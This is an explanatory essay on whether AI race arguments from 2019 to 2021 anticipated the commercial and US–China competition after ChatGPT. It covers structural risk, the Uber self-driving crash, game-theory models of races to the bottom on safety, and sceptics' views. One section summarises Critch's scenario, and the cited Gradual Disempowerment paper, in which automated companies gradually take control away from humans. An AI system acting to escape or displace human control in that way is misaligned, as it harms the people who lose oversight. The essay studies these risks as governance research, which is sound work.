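# Did the AI race arguments of 2019 to 2021 predict the commercial and US–China race after ChatGPT?

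## What is a structural risk from AI, and what has happened since the idea was proposed?

AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2019 and 2021, a group of researchers in this field argued that the main danger from AI might come from the situation its developers are in, more than from any one developer's malice or error. A company or state that fears falling behind has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed, and so do its rivals. At the time, this was mostly a forecast. Evidence to test it has built up since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Testing it means answering three questions that people often treat as one: whether developers raced, whether safety suffered, and whether racing was the reason.

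The arguments rest on the idea of structural risk, meaning risk that comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI. Such a risk would remain even if any single actor behaved differently. The usual source for the idea is *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe that Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, ran on 11 February 2019. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

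### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts in 2019 mostly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when people intend harm, such as by making fake videos for political disruption or turning a small drone into a guided bomb. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Governments can respond to misuse by restricting access and punishing culprits, while engineers can respond to accidents by making systems more robust and easier to interpret.

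Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division useful but too narrow, because it focuses attention on the last step before the harm and so on remedies that act on that step. They use the European railway system before the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

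The article's test for a structural cause is to imagine one agent behaving better and ask whether the risk would fall. Removing a malicious person's motive or access lowers the risk of misuse, and giving an engineer more patience or skill lowers the risk of an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations neither change would do much, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures and make a similar choice. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

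They then separated two directions of influence. One is AI's effect on structure, and their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state collect and process enough data to track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. A rival that feared for its ability to retaliate would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even though the war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said this scenario deserved attention but did not claim it was probable. They saw similar mechanisms in cyber conflict and in markets where AI favours the largest firms.

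The other direction is structure's effect on AI, or how existing competition and institutions shape what developers and users do with the technology. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons carry accident risks but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. Most of the race arguments concern this direction, including the economic argument about companies that other researchers developed later in 2019. But the two directions can reinforce each other. If AI makes a contest look winner-take-all, it changes the structure, and the contest then changes how people build AI.

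### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Some early commentators blamed the car's vision system. In May, Fortune (2018) reported preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact but the automatic braking system was disabled.

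Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to show how an apparent accident can have structural causes. In their account, engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it would still have pushed people to take risks.

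Their account closely matches a 2018 Business Insider investigation, which drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In the November before the crash, a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger inattentive drivers nearby and the human safety driver could take over if the threat was real. One employee pointed out that gentler reactions would also make the ride smoother. The claim that image mattered more than safety in the decision is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given the timing and what insiders said about the pressure on the unit. According to Business Insider's *'We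 have screwed up'*, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi told staff that the investigation did not truly reflect the unit, but he also said, "We have screwed up."

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system was specified to handle. This gives some support to weak perception as an explanation, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had set aside. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced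 all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's oversight of testing.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came close to the structural view when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported. But he was describing the actions and decisions of one organisation that had not put safety first, and he did not say that competition had caused them.

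The article's test gives different answers for this crash depending on whether "the risk" means this collision or collisions of this kind. An attentive driver would probably have prevented this death, so one agent's better behaviour would have mattered that night. It would have done less to prevent the next crash, because Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, left that person to log problems as well as watch the road, and paid some staff bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. The answer also depends on who counts as an agent. If Uber as a whole is the agent, then a better-run Uber could presumably have tested cars in the same market with less danger, and competition was a pressure it could have resisted. Uber faced competition and its safety was poor, but the evidence linking the two is largely testimony about motives. Claims about AI companies after 2022 have the same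 problem.

### Is the category too vague?

The main objection to structural risk as a category is that hardly any harm has only one kind of cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, makes this objection despite being sympathetic to the idea. It treats the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives, and recommends seeing structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural. In a later comment, the post's author went further, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. Sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame, the comment argues, adds confusion because nobody has said what "mostly" means.

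Usage has varied since 2019. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe but used "structural risks" for the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions, without a test about single agents. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) used "systemic" instead and included the AI race itself among the systemic risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extended the same style of argument to a slow loss of human influence driven by the ordinary incentives of companies, states and individuals, which would not require a deliberate scheme by AI systems.

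*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions of structural risk. The paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out the safety strategy of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Its summary defines structural risks much as the 2019 article did, as harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A later passage defines them as harms that nobody intends and that build up slowly enough to leave time for a response. The paper's examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships and the possibility of conscious machines. These have little to do with a race between companies.

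Researchers also disagree about which terms excuse AI developers. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that most of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) is structural. In his view, "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests villains who want to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied in the comments that "structural" is the term that excuses people, because it suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them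 to be less careful.

That worry suggests the best reply to the charge that the term is vague, which is that it identifies risks that need a remedy across all competitors, not just at one company. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended both kinds of remedy. It told Uber to finish building a safety management system, which addresses one company's failings. It also asked federal regulators to require a safety assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission before testing there. Such rules apply to every competitor, so a careful company need not fear that a careless one will gain from its caution. If competition contributed to the crash, only these rules address that part of the cause.

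The remedy is harder to apply between countries because no government stands above them to impose it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought states would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and a credible way to punish violations. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals sometimes meet these conditions. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their technical plan, arguing that such risks are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions.

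So the objection seems right about classification. A reliable count of structural risks is unlikely, and the label does not clear any particular company of fault. But the race arguments depend on the claim that some safety problems will persist until several actors change together, and the objection weakens that claim less. The claim is now fairly ordinary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a separate AI risk.

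### Some terms

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.

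Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to carry out those operations. It comes from specialised chips, usually many thousands working together in data centres. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Because the chips are physical goods, governments can control them. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or AI technology abroad.

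A finished model is much easier to move because its weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that fit in computer files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download from the internet and then use or modify without restriction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed threshold. Shah and colleagues planned for a system that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A stricter definition that they cite requires AI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The choice of definition matters for race arguments because a race to AGI has a clear end only if the competitors can tell when one of them has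 reached it.

### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

- **February 2019:** Zwetsloot and Dafoe publish their article on structural risk.
- **July 2019:** Askell, Brundage and Hadfield publish their paper on cooperation between AI developers.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **November 2024:** A US congressional commission recommends a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.
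- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model with open weights.
- **4 June 2026:** Anthropic calls for a verifiable way for labs to slow down together, as Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported.
- **12 September 2026:** The four biggest AI labs endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
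- **29 September 2026:** Date of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lists it.
- **30 November 2026:** OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence, in the account of NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

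## What exactly did the writing of 2019 to 2021 say competition would do?

The most detailed version of the race argument was about companies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to take less care over safety than they would without competitors. For most of the argument they treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They did not find this plausible, but they thought a company's other motives would mostly favour safety, so leaving them out gave something close to a worst case. They also warned that describing companies this way can help make it true.

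In their account, competition threatens responsible development. A company develops a system responsibly if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and would accept the evidence about how large that risk is. In practice, this means testing the system during development, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay a release or give up a project.

### What safety costs a company

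Some of the costs are direct. A company has to pay for testing, better data and sometimes new research into making a system reliable. It may also have to sell a less impressive product, such as a self-driving car with a lower top speed, or turn down a profitable one, such as facial recognition that could undermine civil liberties.

Being careful also takes time, and the delay matters most if there is a first-mover advantage, meaning a gain from developing or releasing a system before rivals do. The first company may be able to protect its invention with patents or secrecy, and its customers may find it inconvenient to switch later. It can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do.

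Later companies also have advantages, because they can borrow from the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield cited studies in which researchers argued that latecomers often do better overall, and they accepted that this might be true of AI. If so, companies would gain less from speed and have less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

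### Why the usual incentives might fall short

Companies in most industries pay for safety because customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make producers compensate the people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and her co-authors gave five reasons to think that these incentives are weaker in AI.

Customers know too little to reward safety. They cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and complex AI systems are no easier to judge, since even experts struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail is dangerous if a failure could be catastrophic. Companies and regulators also lack good measurements of safety. A company that overestimates how safe its system is will spend too little on safety, and a regulator that cannot judge the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

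Much of the harm also falls on people who neither make nor buy the system, which economists call a negative externality. Biased software for assessing defendants before trial, for example, harms the defendants but may not harm the buyer. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to trace to one company. And because a company cannot pay out more than it has, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

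Regulation could fill these gaps, but good AI rules require detailed technical knowledge, companies can move to countries with looser rules, and regulators may react too slowly. Finally, AI might advance in a sudden leap, and a company years ahead of its rivals might gain so much that it would hardly matter how customers and courts later reacted.

Most of these reasons would apply to a monopoly too. A company with no rivals would still have poorly informed customers, and it could still harm strangers without paying for it. On this account, racing worsens a shortfall in safety that would exist anyway, so poor safety at an AI company is not evidence of a race on its own.

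### How a race to the bottom works

In a race to the bottom on safety, rivals cut safety work in response to one another until all carry more risk than any of them wanted. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each would gain more from coming first than second. If one of them moves staff and computing power from safety work to development, it becomes more likely to come first and the others become less likely, so they have a reason to do the same. Once they have all done it, they are in roughly the order they started in, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and her co-authors wrote that, in the extreme case, companies could cut so much safety work that even winning would barely be worthwhile.

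In this made-up example, two companies are level in a race where the winner earns $100 million and the runner-up $40 million. Each can either test properly, which costs $10 million, or rush. If only one rushes, it wins. If both test or both rush, each has an even chance of winning and so expects $70 million before costs. A company that rushes expects to lose $20 million through accidents, and its rival loses $10 million because the public then distrusts both. The table gives each company's expected profit in millions of dollars.

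| | B tests properly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests properly** | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 80 |
| **A rushes** | A 80, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns $20 million more by rushing. The same is true for B, so both rush. Each then earns $40 million instead of the $60 million it could have earned if both had tested, and each still has an even chance of winning.

These figures leave out harm to the public. Suppose a liability law costs a company that rushes an average of another $30 million for that harm. Each company then earns more by testing, whatever the other does. If its rival tests, it earns $60 million by testing and $50 million by rushing. If its rival rushes, it earns $20 million by testing and $10 million by rushing.

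A smaller first-mover advantage has the same effect. Suppose the winner earns $75 million and the runner-up $65 million in the original table, without the liability law. Rushing alone then earns $55 million, and a company whose rival rushes earns $45 million if it tests and $40 million if it rushes too. Testing again pays better whether the rival tests or rushes. In each of these variants, the companies still compete for first place but no longer skip tests to get it.

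A race to the bottom on safety is what economists call a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off cooperating, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Not all such problems are bad for the public. Askell and her co-authors pointed to price wars, which companies would like to avoid but which mostly benefit their customers. A race to the bottom on safety hurts both the companies and the public, so the companies have their own reason to want to end it.

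### When the argument applies

The argument depends on three conditions. Coming first has to be worth a fair amount to a company, more than one company has to be within reach of the lead, and none of them can have secured it for good. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which the first condition holds, "instead of offering predictions". They concluded that such problems were far from certain to arise, or to last if they did. Strictly, then, the argument fails only if the conditions hold and companies still keep up their safety work without outside rules that force them to.

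The condition about close rivals matters because a company with a large lead can be careful and still win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had shown this in a mathematical model that the 2019 paper drew on. Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The teams also feel some enmity towards one another, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

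If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would find it worth cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 60 per cent, and at that lower enmity a lead of 0.5 would remove the danger entirely.

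Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually raises the risk, and that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The second finding is in tension with the calls for openness that followed in 2019, though telling rivals how capable you are is different from showing them how careful you are.

In their model, the race ends when someone builds the first powerful AI. Askell and her co-authors thought the case for such an endpoint was speculative and that companies might instead be in a perpetual race, where they compete to stay ahead but there is no finishing line. Companies in a perpetual race still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gaps between them are small. The paper cites economic research suggesting that such races tend to produce one dominant leader, which would have less reason to trade safety for speed as it pulled away.

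Very rapid progress makes cooperation harder. Companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating. If AI advances fast enough, only one round of competition may matter, and a company that breaks its word in that round need not fear later retaliation.

### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market quickly, yet they do not generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell and her co-authors thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Together, these pressures raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and customers generally accept. For instance, a company gains nothing by skipping trials if the regulator will not approve an untested drug.

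On this view, the danger in AI comes from competition combined with weak outside rules. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), makes the same point about airlines, which benefit commercially as an industry because governments watch safety closely and investigate every incident.

The paper offers little evidence for this explanation over others, and a footnote gives two alternatives. Trying to build a strong lead may not be the best way to win a technology race, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety a bad strategy. Either could also be true of AI, and then AI companies might not race to the bottom even without much regulation. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because it relies on a comparison with one well-regulated industry and leaves out lightly regulated ones where speed is also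 an advantage.

### What would make cooperation more likely?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield counted a company as cooperating if it maintained an acceptable level of safety work, even if it competed in everything else. They identified five factors that make cooperation more attractive, and OpenAI's summary illustrates several of them with examples from other industries.

| Factor | Meaning | Illustration |
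|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each company is more confident that others will cooperate | Companies publish what they spend on safety |
| Shared Upside | Everyone gains more if all cooperate | Good safety norms, set early, prevent failures and misuse |
| Low Exposure | A company loses less if it cooperates and others do not | Electronics makers that kept using lead solder could not sell in the European Union, so they were little threat to those that stopped |
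| Low Advantage | A company gains less by not cooperating when others do | A maker of non-standard USB connectors finds that they fit almost nothing |
| Shared Downside | Everyone loses more if nobody cooperates | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up and funded its own inspection body |

The factors come from the rule that a company should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected value than not doing so. Let *p* be the chance that its rival cooperates. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only its rival cooperates, and *d* if neither does. It should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Raising *p*, *a* or *b* strengthens the case for cooperating, as does lowering *c* or *d*.

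In the table of made-up profits above, trust makes no difference, because rushing earns $20 million more whatever the rival does. But suppose that when both companies test properly, customers become more confident in AI and each company earns an extra $30 million, for a total of $90 million. The other figures stay the same. A company now earns more by testing if its rival tests ($90 million rather than $80 million), and more by rushing if its rival rushes ($40 million rather than $20 million). On average, testing earns more only if the chance that the rival will test is above two-thirds. If both companies think the chance is lower than that, both will rush, even though each would prefer that they both test.

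Askell and her co-authors counted this as a collective action problem too. They also pointed out that a company has reason to become more suspicious of a rival when it sees that rival becoming more suspicious. They cited a 2018 OpenAI commitment as one attempt to prevent a harmful race. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first.

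The paper recommends four strategies:

1. **Promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation.** This includes correcting the idea that companies can safely ignore the risks, and avoiding needlessly hostile talk about AI development, which can become self-fulfilling.
2. **Collaborate on shared research and engineering problems**, such as methods for proving that a system will behave as intended.
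3. **Open up more of AI development to oversight**, though not all of it, since some information is private or dangerous.
4. **Reward high safety standards**, for example with praise, money or early access to the newest computing hardware, and penalise low ones.

Even the paper's own examples give reason to doubt how much companies can achieve without governments. The nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the US chemicals industry. One possible reason is that the nuclear body works alongside a government regulator that can impose real penalties. The paper also acknowledges that its model is simplified. In practice, companies can cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety without deciding to, and may misread what their rivals are doing.

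### How could rivals check on each other?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors including Askell, Hadfield and Dafoe, addressed that last problem. It argued that AI companies needed to make claims that others could check, and it defined a verifiable claim as one precise enough for evidence to count for or against it. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to verify, at least until someone breaks it down into smaller claims and gathers evidence for each.

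"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes ten ways to make AI developers' claims easier to check. Four concern institutions: outside audits, exercises in which people try to make a system misbehave, rewards for finding flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Three concern software: records of how a company built and used a system, research into how systems reach their decisions, and training methods that protect private data. The other three concern hardware and include measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses.

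One purpose was to let a developer verify that its competitors were following good practice. Brundage and colleagues warned that without such verification, a race to the bottom could start or get worse. In the example above, reliable checking could raise a company's confidence in its rival above two-thirds. But it would not help in the original version, where rushing is the better choice even against a careful rival, unless someone also punished the company that rushed. Brundage and colleagues also said that verification would not be enough on its own and that governments and standards bodies had to change developers' incentives.

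In an appendix on arms control, the authors applied the same reasoning to states. They thought arms control was easier if a weapon seemed more horrible than useful and if few states needed to agree, in addition to the clear lines and monitoring that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked for. AI looked unpromising because it is widely available, has many uses and is hard to monitor. The authors saw hardware as one partial exception because inspectors can count and track chips, so export controls and site visits might work for chips but not for ideas or code. They called this discussion exploratory and expected major practical difficulties.

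They also identified a legal obstacle to cooperation between companies. American courts have consistently refused to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In one case, engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe, and the Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts could object to an agreement between AI companies on the same grounds, even if its purpose was to protect the public.

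### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives a formal model of two states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They had presented it at a political science conference in 2021 and still described it as preliminary. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy what it has. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. How much a state minds losing depends on its enmity towards the other, but the model assumes that both would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

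Stafford and colleagues found that a large lead does not always make a race safer. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning even by gambling, it holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up, which fits the 2019 argument. But if enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it gambles. Catching up would then reduce the danger, because the state could get the same performance from technology it understood better. They compared this to runners near the end of a race, where someone far behind gives up, someone level with the leader has too much to lose by cheating, and someone only a little way behind has the most to gain by cutting a corner.

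The model does not show whether slowing a rival down generally makes the world safer. The authors cautioned against using it to decide whether outsiders should widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggested that reducing enmity might work better. In their model, more enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety research can also increase the danger. In one low-enmity case, neither state used the most powerful version of its technology when each attempt had more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, at least in the safest pattern of behaviour the model allowed. Below about 17 per cent, both always used it. A modest improvement in safety could therefore raise the total risk by making states willing to use a technology they had previously feared to use, though a large enough improvement would still lower it.

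It is uncertain how far any of this applies to companies. The model assumes that someone wins the race outright, even when the two sides are level. According to the paper, a contest that ends only when one side falls too far behind to continue would probably look quite different.

### Processes that no single company controls

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, took the structural idea further than the other writers of the period. A "robust agent-agnostic process" continues even if someone interferes with a single participant, and it does not depend on who does what. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than keeping one person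 away.

Critch saw the race to the bottom on AI safety as a process of this kind, since a company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. But most of the essay is about a broader danger. In its main story, companies that buy software to automate management outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them, and their own boards gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive. Critch then retold the story with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks automating themselves instead of being left behind.

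The retellings explain the idea well, but they are not evidence for it, because Critch chose the endings. Critch also cited policy research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards in other industries, or left them somewhere in the middle. As remedies, the essay proposes giving each company and AI system a stronger preference for human survival, and reducing competitive pressure. Critch thought both were arguably necessary.

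This differs from the forecast in the 2019 paper, in which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worried that companies in a hurry would release systems that did not work safely. In Critch's story, the products sell well and the customers are happy, but people lose control anyway. Figures on companies' safety spending can help test the 2019 forecast, but would be of little use for testing Critch's.

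## What did sceptics expect at the time, and how can the predictions be scored?

Some of the sharpest doubts about AI races came from inside the same small field, including from Jeffrey Ding and Ben Garfinkel, who both worked at the Oxford centre that Dafoe directed. The sceptics objected to different parts of the case, and few rejected all of it. Their expectations matter for scoring because a forecast deserves little credit for an event its critics also expected.

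### Was there an arms race?

In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said the United States was "in the process of potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (Foreign Policy, 2019).

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that the phrase "AI arms race" was wrong. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

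Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the condition about comparable strength, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the US defence department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Wallace's test concerns the growth of spending rather than its level, but the figure is small enough to support Scharre's conclusion, because even doubling AI spending in a year would have increased the department's whole budget by only about 0.7 per cent. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most of the investment came from private companies and went mainly to things other than weapons.

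This is a good argument against the phrase, but it barely weakens the arguments of 2019, which never required military budgets to surge. Scharre accepted their mechanism. He thought armed forces had strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but feared that they would skip tests to field AI before their rivals, which he called a "race to the bottom" on safety. He also asked governments to stop talking about an arms race, since such talk could encourage other states to take shortcuts. American officials have since gone the other way. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying "speed wins" about military AI.

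Scharre's most detailed example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign rival, so the case is much weaker evidence that rivalry causes haste than that haste is dangerous.

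### How strong was China?

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, compared China's 2017 national AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans, and built an index to measure any country's AI potential. He judged that China was still catching up in hardware, and that its work on algorithms was high-quality but lacked fundamental innovation.

Other measures made China look stronger. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* reported that China won about 900 facial recognition patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. But Ding told the magazine that the overall position was more complicated, and Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported Ding's view that people were exaggerating China's strength.

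Ding held to this view for years. He told Asterisk, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that he had not seen a Chinese paper from 2020 to 2022 describing a large language model trained using human ratings of its answers, though he might have missed one. American labs were using that technique by then. In EIG's December 2024 podcast interview, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he still described China as "very much a fast follower".

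If Ding was right, the United States and China were less closely matched than American politicians believed, and the race argument applied less strongly to them. But a government that overestimates its rival has the same reason to hurry as one whose rival is close, and American companies also had close rivals at home. So his work gives grounds to expect that Americans would fear China more than its actual position justified, but much weaker grounds to expect that there would be no race.

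### Was there enough evidence?

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, objected that people were acting on arguments nobody had properly worked out. He discussed the idea that states competing over AI would become more likely to go to war, which he found plausible and important but too little researched to take for granted. He also warned of "justification drift". If a community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, it may be looking for reasons to support a conclusion it has already reached.

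The race arguments are open to that suspicion because they gained attention around the time that many researchers were losing confidence in an older argument, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else and pursues a badly chosen goal. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel compared the older argument to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, so its conclusion could still be true but had not been established. His estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from a safety failure had fallen roughly tenfold. He also said that claims about AI and war often came from short articles and needed checking against history.

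In a 2020 online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He thought this was more than enough to justify a lot of work.

Most of Garfinkel's criticism concerned the older argument, so it counts against the race arguments only indirectly. In the same discussion he made a structural argument of his own, about the spread of farming. Some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering. But farming gave an edge to the groups that adopted it, and with no authority above them, other groups had to follow or lose influence. Garfinkel therefore seems to have accepted that competition can override what people want, but he wanted better evidence of how much it would do so with AI.

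### Would the market reward safety?

Economists' standard reply to the fear of a race to the bottom is that competition can improve safety, because a company trusted by its customers has a reputation to lose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected this effect to be weaker in AI than in other industries.

A study of aviation gave the sceptics some support. In 2020, Will Hunt, a graduate researcher at Berkeley, interviewed experts across the industry about how competition was affecting its use of AI. According to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which published the study, he found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta (2020), summarizing the study, described the merits of starting with less critical tasks, such as planning routes and predicting maintenance, before moving to flight control. But governments regulate aviation strictly,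 so Hunt's finding fits the 2019 explanation, that outside rules stop competitors from cutting safety, as well as it fits the sceptics' view.

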